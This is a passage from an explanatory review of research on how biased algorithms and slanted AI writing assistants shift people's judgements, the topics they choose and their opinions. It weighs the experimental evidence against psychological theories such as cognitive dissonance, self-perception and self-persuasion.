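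The same process can make people more accurate. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A biased algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high raised people's estimates by about 2 points, or 8% of its bias, over 30 rounds. In a follow-up with five blocks of rounds, people's bias averaged 5 points and grew over time. An algorithm whose errors were as large on average but went in both directions did not bias people's estimates, which suggests that the consistency of the errors matters as well as their size.

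In both tasks, the influence grew with repetition, at least within a session. This makes it less likely that people get used to a biased tool and start to discount it, although a few hundred quick judgements are a poor model of years spent writing emails. Participants also knew that the AI's answer was about to appear, so some may have leaned towards it in advance to avoid another disagreement. If so, their first answers were not fully independent of the AI.

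### After the AI has gone

In an experiment with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, Glickman and Sharot had participants make their final judgements without the AI. The researchers had not added any bias to the generator, but when asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants saw six faces at a time and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager, both before and after viewing the generated images. They picked the white man 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after. In a control group that viewed abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%. However, the question has no right answer, and some participants may have taken the images as a hint about what the researchers expected.

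In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) used a task with a clear rule. Participants acted as doctors looking for an invented disease in pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. Half learned that a sample with more dark cells was positive, and the other half learned the opposite. A label above each picture showed the advice of a fictitious AI, which was right about 50 of the 60 samples and wrong about the ten with 40% dark cells.

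In the first of three experiments, students who had the AI misjudged 2.2 of those ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 for students without it. The second experiment, with 199 people, added 25 samples that everyone judged unaided. On samples with the 40/60 mix, people made errors 35% of the time while they had the AI and 18% of the time after it was switched off. The group that never had the AI made errors 6% and 5% of the time in the same two phases. The AI had therefore added 29 percentage points of error, 13 of which remained without it.

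More of the error remained in the third experiment. People who began with the AI misjudged 37% of the 40/60 samples with its help and 33% afterwards, a fall that was not statistically significant. A second group worked alone first and misjudged only 7%. Vicente and Matute had expected this practice to protect the second group, but its error rate also rose to 37% with the AI's help.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that persisted. People may have stopped looking closely and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The results for samples with the reverse mix, 60% dark and 40% light, fit a learned rule better. These samples are about as hard to judge as the ones people kept getting wrong, so someone who wasn't looking closely should have misjudged them too, but people who had used the AI got only 1% to 2% of them wrong after it was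 gone. A learned rule also fits the results for new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI put an average of 2.9 out of five of these in the category it had wrongly favoured, compared with 2.2 for the control group.

Error rates varied widely between people. After the AI was switched off in the second experiment, the standard deviation of the error rates was 31 percentage points, nearly twice what chance would produce if everyone had the same 18% risk of error. A minority of participants probably made most of the mistakes, while many others went back to the rule. Most participants who used the AI said they had noticed errors in its advice (58% in the second experiment and 81% in the third), but they may not have been the people who repeated those errors.

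Later experiments found the effect again. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, gave the task to 86 medical students and found that those who had used the AI still made more errors after it was removed. Their medical training was little help, because the disease was invented and the rule concerned only the colour of the cells. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, included a control group that never had the AI. In the unaided phase, this group misjudged 6% of the samples on which the AI had been wrong, compared with 24% for people who had used it without any warning about errors. Similar results across several samples are unlikely to be due to chance, but all of these experiments used nearly the same task, and Vicente and Matute worked on every one. Tests by other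 teams with other tasks would show how general the effect is.

Real medical work also provides a hint of this effect. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions about a kidney condition in children. The clinicians seem to have worked out intuitively which criteria the model relied on. A case study without a comparison group can't rule out other reasons for the change.

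None of these experiments shows how long an acquired bias lasts. The 2023 paper calls the influence long-term, but participants began the unaided phase right after the assisted one. In the 2026 experiments with online participants, the whole session took about 13 or 14 minutes. Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to establish whether the bias lasts. In their own data, people who judged the faces alone began with a lean towards "more sad" that largely disappeared with practice, even without a partner to correct them. A bias picked up from an AI might fade in the same way, especially in jobs where people later find out that they were wrong.

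### Separate answers and blended text

In all of these experiments, the AI's contribution was separate from the person's own. Participants saw a label above a tissue sample, a highlighted word or a second answer, and could compare it with their own judgment, which is harder to do when AI text is blended with their own writing. The experiments, like the attitude shifts after co-writing, suggest that people can absorb an AI's bias and apply it unaided, but the experiments can't show whether blending makes this more or less likely.

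When Glickman and Sharot presented the AI's answers as another person's, participants switched about half as often and their first answers drifted less. Part of the influence therefore came from knowing that an AI was involved. Writers also know this when a grey suggestion appears, and may defer to it for the same reason. Once the suggested words have blended into the essay, writers may defer to them less, but they may also lose a reason to doubt them and could come to treat the argument as their own. It is therefore hard to guess whether the bias would last when they judge alone.

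The size of the effects doesn't carry over to opinions either. Participants judging an invented disease had only a short rule and the AI to go on, whereas someone writing about the death penalty can draw on values, memories and conversations with other people. Researchers could isolate the effect of blending by giving one group inline suggestions and another the same text in a side panel, then having both groups judge new, related questions without the AI some days later. The existing writing experiments have no side-panel group, and the judgement experiments, which do test people without the AI, don't involve blending.

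## What do suggestions do to the way people write?

A survey taken after someone writes an essay can show that their view has changed, but not what happened while they were typing. To find that out, researchers have to observe people as they write. Around 1980, John Hayes and Linda Flower of Carnegie-Mellon University asked people to write essays while saying aloud everything they were thinking. The model of writing they built from those recordings helps identify the step that an inline suggestion interrupts.

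### How people find ideas on their own

*A Cognitive Model of the Writing Process in Adults* (Hayes and Flower, 1983) divides writing into planning, translating and reviewing. Planning includes finding ideas, which the writer does by searching memory with a cue from the topic and the intended readers. Whatever comes to mind becomes the cue for the next search, so ideas arrive in chains. Someone writing about social media might think of a cousin abroad, then of a video call at New Year, then of how much the call meant to their grandmother. A useless idea breaks the chain, and the writer starts again from the assignment or from an earlier useful idea. Translating means turning the ideas into sentences, and reviewing means checking those sentences for errors and against the writer's goals.

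Writers don't go through these processes in a fixed order. Editing, which is part of reviewing, can interrupt at any moment, because reading or writing a faulty sentence triggers it automatically. New ideas can also interrupt other work, but they come in longer chains when the writer is deliberately looking for them. In one recording, Hayes and Flower counted 48 ideas. The 32 that came while the writer was looking for ideas formed chains averaging 6.4 ideas, compared with 2.0 for the 16 that came while he was organising his material and writing sentences.

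They had formally tested the model only on that recording, and Hayes later changed it a good deal. In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, he explains why he added working memory and no longer treats planning and reviewing as separate processes. But to see how suggestions might interfere, we need only accept that writers draw ideas from memory and need time to do it.

Much of this work is invisible from outside. An observer would have seen another writer in the 1983 report shut a door and do nothing else for 160 seconds before writing a first sentence. The recording showed that the writer did a lot of planning in that time.

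An inline assistant responds to this kind of pause, when the writer may well be searching for an idea. If Hayes and Flower are right, a finished sentence at the cursor interrupts that search, because people start checking a sentence as soon as they read it. The sentence may also become the cue for the writer's next idea. For example, a writer who has got as far as the cousin abroad reads that social media makes teenagers lonely, and then thinks of a lonely teenager instead of the call at New Year.

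### Reactive writing

To find out whether suggestions have this effect, Bhat and colleagues asked 19 people in the United States and Britain to write about social media with an assistant whose suggestions either praised or criticised it. Immediately afterwards, each person watched a replay of their session in a video interview. The interviewer paused the replay at particular suggestions and asked what the person had been thinking and what they had planned to write.

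Bhat and colleagues concluded that many participants had stopped asking themselves what they thought and instead asked whether they agreed with the suggestion. They call this reactive writing, in which judging suggestions replaces finding one's own ideas. They divide it into three stages: attention capture, agreement-governed inclusion and post-hoc personalization.

Attention capture is the interruption a suggestion causes when it appears. One participant, a trained writer, had stopped to compose a thought when a suggested sentence appeared, and said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The writer began typing very fast to keep the suggestions away, which presumably left even less time to think. Another participant also found the suggestions distracting, but said that reading and judging a sentence took less effort than coming up with one.

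In the next stage, agreement-governed inclusion, the writer keeps a suggestion if they agree with it. Weak agreement is often enough. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but the assistant kept raising fake news, mental health and harassment. The participant accepted these points because they "weren't wrong". Someone who only checks whether a suggestion is true won't notice that it isn't what they meant to say. Good prose made suggestions even easier to accept. Another participant thought the sentences sounded as if an expert had written them, and after the first few began pressing Tab to accept them without reading to the end.

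Post-hoc personalization means making a suggestion one's own after accepting it. One participant accepted a sentence about social media connecting people all over the world, found it too generic, and added an explanation of how social media connects people and a personal experience. The participant started with the claim and looked for a memory to support it, whereas in Hayes and Flower's account the memory would have come first and led to the claim.

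People can reject a suggestion and still be influenced by it. One participant disliked a favourable suggestion and felt an urge to "push back at it". They kept their own position but wrote critically about the topic the assistant had suggested.

Interviews like these can show how something might work, but not how often it happens. The replay reminded participants of what had been on the screen, but they could only guess what they would have written without the suggestions. The interviewers also mentioned the suggestion as a possible source when they asked where the idea for a sentence had come from, which may have encouraged people to see a connection. Three of the 19 participants experienced the assistant mainly as an intrusion.

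### More text accepted than time saved

Bhat and colleagues also analyzed a larger dataset, the logs of the 2023 social media experiment, which record every keystroke and suggestion. After they removed incomplete records and outliers, they had 1,291 sessions, including 462 from people who wrote without an assistant.

On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but saved only about 7.5% of the time, spending roughly 249 seconds on the essay compared with 269 seconds in the control group. They would have saved about 83 seconds instead of 20 if the accepted text had taken no time and they had written the rest at their usual speed.

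Reading and judging the suggestions probably took up much of the difference. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds per session, while the person was not typing. People also pause when they write alone, so Bhat and colleagues calculated how long suggestions would have been visible if the control group had been given them, which was 72 seconds. People with an assistant therefore spent about 40 seconds longer in these pauses. The logs don't record whether they were reading the suggestion, waiting for a better one or thinking about something else, but the interviews make reading a likely explanation.

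*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found a similarly small time saving in a more recent experiment with longer texts. People with an AI assistant wrote for 18.6 minutes on average, about 10% less than the 20.6 minutes for people without one. The researchers point out that reading, evaluating and revising the AI's output takes effort. But they also rewarded participants for originality or quality, which gave them a reason not to rely on the AI just to finish sooner.

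How people spent their time matters more to the question of influence than how long they took. In the social media experiment, participants worked nearly as long with an assistant as without one, but they seem to have spent more of that time on the assistant's ideas and less on their own.

### Whose topics?

To check whether the assistant's ideas turned up in the essays, Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics, such as privacy, mental health, and news and learning. The critical assistant often brought up addiction, bullying and loneliness, while the favourable one tended to suggest global connections and access to information. Compared with the control group's essays, those written with an assistant leaned towards that assistant's topics and covered a narrower range. For example, addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6%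 of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' essays.

The pattern held across topics. Across 40 pairs of figures (20 topics with each of two assistants), a topic's share of the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its share of the essays (R² = 0.85). When a topic's share of the suggestions was 10 percentage points higher, its share of the essays was about 6.4 points higher. In the text people typed themselves, the relationship was weaker but still clear (R² = 0.51).

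The R² of 0.85 describes group averages, in which differences between individuals largely cancel out, so it doesn't show that the assistant almost dictated the essays. The topics of any one essay would be much harder to predict. People also influenced the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever they had already written. If someone starts a sentence about bullying, the assistant is likely to suggest text about bullying, and the topic then appears in both the essay and the suggestions even though the person thought of it first.

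The comparison with the control group doesn't have this problem, because Jakesch and colleagues assigned people to the assistants at random. The differences in topics between the groups are therefore good evidence that the assistants caused them. The correlations are a less reliable guide to how strong the effect was.

### What acceptance rates miss

Companies can easily count how many suggestions their users accept, but that count can miss the influence of suggestions on what people type themselves. Bhat and colleagues compared cases in which a person had seen at least one suggestion on a topic with cases in which they had seen none. The odds that the topic appeared in the essay were 3.97 times as high after a suggestion. When the researchers excluded accepted text and looked only at words the person had typed, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

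Suppose 20 in 100 people would mention privacy without prompting. An odds ratio of 3.97 would raise that to about 50. If we count only the words people type themselves, an odds ratio of 1.65 would raise the same starting figure of 20 to about 29. The nine extra people would be discussing privacy in words they typed themselves, so an acceptance rate would not measure this part of the assistant's influence.

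Word counts support a similar conclusion. For each suggestion a person saw on a topic, their essay contained about 4.4 more words on it, nearly 2 of which they had typed themselves. Measuring influence by accepted text alone would therefore miss over 40% of the association.

However, the figure of 1.65 includes people who accepted suggestions as well as people who turned them down. Someone who accepts a sentence about addiction and then types an example from their own life is counted, for instance. The figure also includes people who raised a topic before the assistant did, because the analysis added up each session without checking which came first. Some of the association would therefore exist even if suggestions had no influence on what people typed. Bhat and colleagues accept that their work is "not strictly causal". A stronger test would choose the suggestions' topics at random, regardless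 of what the person planned to write.

### Changing what people say about themselves

In an experiment reported in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on an online hospitality platform, and could use the texts of 192. Everyone had an assistant that suggested ways to complete their sentences. It ran on one of three versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had further trained each version on sentences from Airbnb hosts' profiles about a different topic: interests and hobbies, work and education, or hosting guests. Participants didn't know which version they had.

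The texts averaged about 114 words. This table gives the average number of words that participants wrote on each topic:

| The assistant favoured | Interests and hobbies | Work and education | Hospitality and guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests and hobbies | 19.6 | 5.6 | 37.5 |
| Work and education | 7.3 | 14.3 | 28.8 |
| Hospitality and guests | 10.2 | 6.2 | 40.7 |

People wrote more than twice as much about their jobs and education when the assistant favoured that topic. When it favoured interests, they wrote roughly twice as much about those, or more, depending on the comparison group. The effect was smaller for hospitality, probably because anyone introducing themselves to guests would write about hosting anyway.

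Poddar and colleagues also looked for influence beyond the accepted text. People with the interests assistant wrote roughly 12 more words about their interests than people with the work assistant. The researchers' statistical model predicts a gap of about 10 words even between people who accepted no suggestions. This predicted gap agrees with the social media logs, but it is weaker evidence than the figures in the table. The assistants were assigned at random, but participants chose how much to accept, and those who accepted little may have differed from the rest in other ways.

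The experiment has other weaknesses. The two researchers who sorted the sentences into topics knew which assistant each participant had used, which could have affected their decisions in doubtful cases. Nobody wrote without an assistant, so it is unclear how far each one moved people from what they would normally have said. But the experiment does separate topics from opinions, because hobbies and jobs don't belong to opposite sides of an argument. The social media study can't do this, because it is hard to write about addiction to social media without criticising social media. Some of the change in topics there may just be the change in opinion measured in another way.

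### Free to judge, but not to choose

Everything these participants wrote about themselves may have been true, since someone who both paints and works as a nurse can honestly mention either. The interviewees in the social media study felt in control because they could reject or change any sentence, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

Suppose a writer agrees with five arguments in favour of social media and five against it, but has room for only four. Writing alone, they might use two of each. If an assistant suggests only arguments against, they may use four of those and still agree with every sentence. Checking each suggestion keeps them from saying things they think are false, but it does not make the selection balanced.

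Bhat and colleagues compare this with agenda-setting, a theory about the news media. Research has found that the public comes to consider issues important when the news covers them prominently. Bernard Cohen observed that the press may fail to tell people what to think but is very good at telling them "what to think about". An assistant that keeps mentioning bullying could likewise make the issue seem important to a writer who is still deciding what to say.

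The comparison with agenda-setting goes slightly beyond the evidence. Agenda-setting researchers ask people which issues matter most to them, but Bhat and Poddar and their colleagues measured only what people wrote about. Someone who writes 14 words about their job because an assistant suggested the topic may not see work as more central to their identity.

### Suggestions that wait for the writer

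The assistant in the social media study was strongly slanted and unusually intrusive, offering text at nearly every pause whether or not the writer wanted help. Bhat and colleagues warn that such frequent prompting may make reactive writing look more common than it is with less intrusive tools, and they recommend showing inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is clear. In a week-long trial described in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers felt that help was well timed when it fitted what they were trying to do at that moment. A timer that only measures pauses in typing can't distinguish a writer who is stuck from one who is thinking.

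In two experiments with older models, writers could press a key to ask for suggestions. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) collected 300 short opinion essays from 38 experienced writers, who wrote some alone and others with one of two language models. Writers accepted a suggestion about 70% of the times they asked for one, and the models produced roughly a third of the text. But the phrases that people typed themselves were about as varied as those in essays written alone. Padmakumar and He concluded that the models had not affected people's own word choice or arguments.

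The two analyses measured different things, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the social media logs. Padmakumar and He asked whether the writers' own contributions became more alike, not whether each writer took up the topics they were offered. If one person sees a suggestion about homework and another sees one about friendship, both can follow their suggestions without their writing becoming more alike. People who ask for help may also have already had time to think, and so have ideas of their own to protect. Neither study compared automatic suggestions with requested ones, so they can't show how much the interruption itself matters.

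The other experiment suggests that the writer's habits matter too. In *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (Umarova, Wise and colleagues, 2025), 29 students wrote essays about subjects such as climate change. In one essay they could request possible next sentences, and in another, questions to think about. The researchers had expected the ready-made sentences to hold back the students' ideas, but the effect depended on how students used them. Students produced the most new ideas when they and the AI built on each other's ideas, and nearly as many when they worked mostly from their own. They produced the fewest when the AI supplied most of the ideas. One student put together a whole article by sorting and repeating suggestions, didn't read it properly until the interview afterwards, and then found that it made no sense.

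Reactive writing is therefore not inevitable, although students who think actively may have more ideas with any tool. An assistant can also still steer the essays of students who think actively. One of the engaged students, writing about climate change, received an awkward suggestion about efficient road networks. Instead of immediately accepting or rejecting it, the student wondered what it meant, looked into how city planning affects the climate, and wrote about that. Umarova and colleagues count this as a success, and it was one for a student learning about a subject. But the student wrote about city planning because the model had mentioned roads, and an equally curious writer with a slanted assistant could explore only the topics that favour one side.

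## Why would writing a view make someone hold it?

Psychologists were studying how people come to believe what they say or write long before AI writing tools existed. In a typical experiment, participants argued for a view they rejected and were then asked their own opinion. Their opinions often moved towards the view they had argued for, but researchers disagreed about why.

Their disagreement matters for co-writing too. Suppose the writer mildly favoured the death penalty before she pressed Tab to accept a sentence about the Eighth Amendment, and a few minutes later said in a survey that she was unsure. She may have felt uneasy about contradicting herself, or inferred her opinion from the essay. She may also have talked herself into the argument, or found it convincing when she read it.

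### Contradicting oneself

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, holds that people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts conflict, and try to relieve it. The writer knows that she supports the death penalty and that she has just called it unconstitutional. She can't take back what she wrote once she has submitted the essay, but she can relieve the discomfort by changing her opinion to match it.

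In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) related the amount of dissonance to the fraction D/(D + C), where D is everything that conflicts with what the person said and C is everything that justifies having said it. To use invented numbers, if D is 4, the fraction is 0.8 when there is little justification (C = 1) and 0.25 when there is a lot (C = 12). A small reward provides less justification than a large one, so it should leave more dissonance and change opinions more.

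To test this, they had 71 male Stanford students spend an hour putting spools on a tray and turning pegs. They then paid some of the students $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was secretly working for the researchers, that the tasks were fun. An interviewer later asked all the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks were, from −5 to 5. The average was −0.45 among students who had not praised the tasks, −0.05 among those paid $20 and 1.35 among those paid $1.

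The $1 students don't seem to have convinced themselves by arguing harder. Festinger and Carlsmith recorded the conversations, and raters judged the $20 students slightly more convincing, if anything. But the groups were small, with 20 students in each after the researchers discarded 11. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group, including two who had admitted that the tasks were boring. People who resist like this are probably also less likely to change their minds, so leaving them out could have exaggerated the effect.

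Later researchers usually varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay, because someone who could have refused has no outside excuse. Users of a writing assistant have this freedom with every suggestion. But dissonance also requires a conflict with what the person believes, and the interviews on reactive writing suggest that people mostly accept sentences they at least weakly agree with. The theory fits better when someone in a hurry accepts a suggested claim they disagree with.

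### Inferring an opinion from one's own words

In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in his self-perception theory that people sometimes work out their own opinions as they would someone else's, by looking at what they have said and done. Bem had people hear a description of a student who took $1 or $20 to praise the boring tasks, then guess what he really thought of them. They guessed that the $1 student had liked the tasks more. These listeners had no dissonance to relieve, so Bem argued that Festinger and Carlsmith's students could have reached their answers by the same reasoning.

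People need to infer their opinions from what they write only when they have little else to go on. Greenwald (1975) quotes Bem and a colleague, who limited self-perception theory to cases in which a person's internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". That describes someone who has never thought much about fracking, but not a lifelong opponent of the death penalty. With an AI assistant, the inference can also go wrong in a new way, because a writer may infer her opinion from a sentence the assistant wrote.

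The two theories may apply to different situations. Russell Fazio, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper argued in 1977 that self-perception explains why people change their minds after expressing a view they find acceptable, and dissonance explains why they do so after expressing one they reject. If they are right, self-perception is the better explanation for most co-writing.

### Persuading oneself

In the 1950s, Irving Janis and Bert King had people give speeches for a view they disagreed with. According to Festinger and Carlsmith's summary, people who improvised a speech moved towards its position more than people who only listened to it or read out a prepared text. Janis and King thought the improvisers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments and rehearsing them. Janis and others later called part of this process biased scanning, in which someone defending a position searches for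 reasons in its favour and, for a while, judges them with less hostility.

Part of the shift in opinion can happen before a person writes anything. For *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) asked 50 students whether college education should be general or specialised, then told them which side they would have to defend in an essay. The students judged whether ten arguments, five for each side, were valid, and then gave their opinion again. The experiment ended before they wrote any essays. On a 20-point scale, their final opinions were about 2 points closer to the assigned side than they would have been under the opposite assignment.

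The students' judgements of the arguments suggest a reason. Greenwald scored these judgements from −10 (all favouring general education) to 10 (all favouring specialised education). In a separate control group with no essay to prepare, supporters of the two sides were 5.4 points apart, because each favoured the arguments for their own view. Among students preparing to argue against their own view, the gap was 1.7 points and not statistically significant. Greenwald thought "biased scanning" was a poor name because these students were judging more fairly than usual.

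When a writing assistant suggests a sentence at the cursor, it prompts the writer to consider whether she can use it, even though it hasn't assigned her a side. She may judge the sentence more fairly than if an opponent had made the same point. Greenwald warned that people may be this fair only to new information, because they already have replies to familiar arguments.

Accepting a whole sentence is also more like reading out a prepared speech than improvising one. Writers who accepted a claim and then added an example from their own lives came closer to improvising. If self-persuasion causes the shift, their views should shift more than those of the one in ten who let the model write most of the post, but nobody has reported that comparison.

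The evidence on what makes people search for arguments is mixed. In two experiments reported in *The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy* (1977), people preparing to argue against their own view could listen to arguments on both sides. When they had time for only half of the material, they mostly chose arguments for the side they had to defend. When they had time for all of it, they started with arguments for their own view. The amount of money offered affected neither their choices nor their attitudes, which counts against the idea that larger rewards make people search harder and so persuade themselves more.

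### Adapting to the reader

In 1978, Tory Higgins and William Rholes described an effect they called "saying is believing". Participants read about a man and then described him in writing to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. They wrote more favourable descriptions when they thought the reader liked him. Afterwards, their memories and impressions of the man had shifted in the same direction, but only if they had actually written the message.

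Gerald Echterhoff and others have since found the effect repeatedly, mostly by having people write similar descriptions of a person. It was weak or absent when writers adapted the message for money, or for a reader they regarded as an outsider. Writers who showed the effect may have treated agreement with a reader they trusted as evidence that the message was true.

Of the four theories that depend on writing, this one is the hardest to apply to an AI assistant, because the assistant is not the reader. It could still apply if writers take the suggestions as a hint about what their readers want to hear. Participants in the social media experiment replied to strangers on a mock discussion page, and the researchers told them nothing about those strangers' views.

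### Explanations that don't depend on writing

The suggestions may simply have contained good arguments. Jakesch and colleagues call this informational influence and note that some suggestions may have made people think of benefits or drawbacks of social media they would otherwise have missed.

People may also defer to a source that seems expert. In the classic study, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people the same articles but attributed them to either trusted or distrusted sources. More people moved towards an article's position when they trusted its source, though the difference had largely disappeared four weeks later.

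Participants in the social media experiment rated the assistant's expertise highly. Among people whose views it supported, 84% called it knowledgeable and expert. Even among people it contradicted, only 15% said it was not. Jakesch and colleagues treat these ratings as a sign of normative influence, in which people change their views to meet others' expectations and gain acceptance, but someone can trust an expert without wanting the expert's approval. Participants' comments suggested they did not feel obliged to go along with the assistant, which counts against a wish for approval but not against trust.

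### What each explanation predicts

None of these theories was designed for AI tools, so the predictions below are inferences from the original versions.

| Explanation | People who accept no suggestions | People with firm prior views | People who feel free to refuse | People who only read the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | Little shift, unless their own words lean the same way | Large shift if they write against their view | Larger shift than people who feel forced | No shift |
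| Self-perception | Little shift, unless their own words lean the same way | Little shift | Larger shift than people who feel forced | No shift |
| Self-persuasion | Shift if they think of reasons for that side | Smaller shift on familiar issues | No clear difference | Smaller shift than writers |
| Saying is believing | Little shift, unless they adapt their own words | Smaller shift | Depends more on wanting to agree with the reader | No shift |
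| New arguments | Shift | Little shift if they know the arguments | No difference | Same shift as writers |
| Deference to an expert | Shift | Smaller shift if they trust their own judgement more | No clear difference | Same shift, if they trust the source equally |

### A large test of freedom to refuse

Researchers have tested the prediction about freedom on a far larger scale than the other predictions, though without AI. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At most laboratories, two groups had up to five minutes to write arguments for higher tuition fees at their own university, which nearly all students opposed. The experimenter reminded one group that taking part was voluntary and told the other to begin without that reminder. A third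 group got the same reminder but wrote about other policies the university should look into.

The reminder made students feel freer to refuse (6.5 on a 9-point scale, compared with 4.4), but it did not make them more favourable to higher fees. On a scale from 1 to 9, average support was 2.60 with the reminder and 2.66 without it (d = −0.03). Students who had written about other policies averaged 2.14, so arguing for higher fees raised support (d = 0.26).

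This was a surprising failure for one of the best-known findings in social psychology. An earlier review of similar experiments had put the average effect at d = 0.81. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) examined 104 earlier experiments, which averaged about 17 people per group. None had the 86 people per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.43, which is typical in social psychology, and none was preregistered. Small studies can produce large effects by chance, and researchers are most likely to publish those results.

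Critics replied that even the students who got no reminder felt moderately free to refuse, so both groups may have felt dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues point out that the "low-choice" groups in nine earlier studies felt even freer, yet those researchers still took their results as support for the theory. Sleegers and colleagues think the effect of choice is weak at best, though they don't think they have disproved dissonance theory. Their view of choice seems right, since an effect that depends on such exact conditions would rarely matter in everyday writing.

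The effect of writing itself is harder to interpret. Students who argued for higher fees felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other policies. Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence for dissonance theory over self-perception theory, which doesn't involve discomfort. But among students who had the reminder and argued for higher fees, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to the increase. The discomfort may have come from the unpleasant task without changing anyone's mind. Vaidis and colleagues also accept that the students may have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons. The experiment can't rule this out because no group only read arguments for higher fees.

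A few minutes of one-sided writing shifted attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation without any AI. The shifts in the social media experiment were similar, even though its participants wrote more balanced texts and started with less extreme views. AI may therefore shift attitudes without being especially persuasive, just by getting people to write something more one-sided than they would have written alone. The result also suggests that knowing they can refuse isn't enough to protect people.

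### Comparing the predictions with the co-writing results

In the experiment on standardized testing, attitudes reportedly shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions, though this is less certain than the overall shift. Dissonance and self-perception would have trouble explaining this if they depend on borrowed sentences, because these people had none to justify or learn from. But the suggestions may have influenced what they typed, in which case both theories could still apply. People might even treat words they typed themselves as better evidence of their opinion than suggestions they accepted. New arguments, deference and self-persuasion can all explain the result more directly.

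The assistant also shifted attitudes more than a list of the same arguments did. New arguments alone can't easily explain that, unless people paid more attention to them when they appeared at the cursor. Deference can't easily explain it either, unless the assistant seemed more expert than the list. Self-persuasion explains it better, since Janis and King found that improvising likewise persuaded people more than listening did. But people who read the list also wrote an essay, so they too could have persuaded themselves, and the comparison doesn't show what reading alone would have done.

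Posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues also reason that if the arguments had convinced people, the posts should have moved towards that side gradually. This counts against a slow build-up of arguments, but suggestions appeared so quickly that a single good point could have changed the first sentence. The finding is also about the text, not the writer's attitude.

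They also point out that the assistant strongly influenced people who accepted many of its suggestions, and take this as support for a behavioural explanation such as self-perception. But people who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more of its text, so their agreement may have come first.

Participants' recollections of their earlier views were also slanted. In 1970, Bem and Keith McConnell reported a similar slant after people had written essays against their own views, and argued that people who no longer remember their old opinion have no conflict to feel uncomfortable about. Supporters of dissonance theory can reply that changing the memory is one way to get rid of the discomfort, so this result doesn't decide between the two theories.

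Prior knowledge could help separate the explanations, but the evidence is limited. In the story-writing experiments on science funding and satellites, people who knew less about the topic tended to change their views more, which self-perception, self-persuasion and new arguments all predict.

On balance, self-persuasion fits the findings best, though new arguments and trust in the assistant may also contribute. It is also the hardest explanation to rule out, because almost anyone whose view shifts could have thought of reasons without writing them down. Jakesch and colleagues write that they "cannot ascertain the mechanism of persuasion". Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the later experiments were not designed to identify one either, but named dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning as possibilities.

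### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would randomly assign what participants have so far chosen for themselves. One starting point is the experiment in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* (Sarup, 1981), which compared people who argued for a position, people who only received the arguments, and a control group, on both important and unimportant issues.

To test why writing with an AI assistant shifts people's views, researchers could have one group write with the suggestions in a side panel and no way to insert them. Another group could watch a replay of someone else's writing session, including the suggestions, without writing anything. If the people watching shifted as much as the writers, new arguments or deference to the assistant would be enough to explain the effect. To measure deference, researchers could describe the same assistant to some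 people as an expert system and to others as a basic tool that predicts common phrases. They could also vary what participants believe about their readers' opinions, which should matter if people come to believe what they write to suit their readers.

Dissonance and self-perception are harder to tell apart, but Greenwald describes a case in which they predict opposite results. Researchers could survey people some weeks before the writing task, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, and show half of them their old answers just before they write. If dissonance causes the shift in views, the reminder should increase it, because the conflict between people's old answers and their writing would be harder to overlook. If self-perception causes the shift, the reminder should reduce it, because people would no longer need to infer their views from what they wrote.

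Even this part of the experiment would need many people. Suppose the assistant normally shifts attitudes by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reminder either doubles that shift or removes it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, the experiment would need about 785 people in each of four groups (with and without the assistant, and with and without the reminder), or roughly 3,100 in total. That is about twice as many as in the largest of the three opinion experiments, although adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce the number.

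## Do people notice the influence or remember its source?

Writers who notice that an assistant's suggestions consistently favor one side can discount them, whether the suggestions would otherwise have influenced them through self-persuasion, new arguments or trust. Most participants in the opinion experiments said they had not noticed any such slant.

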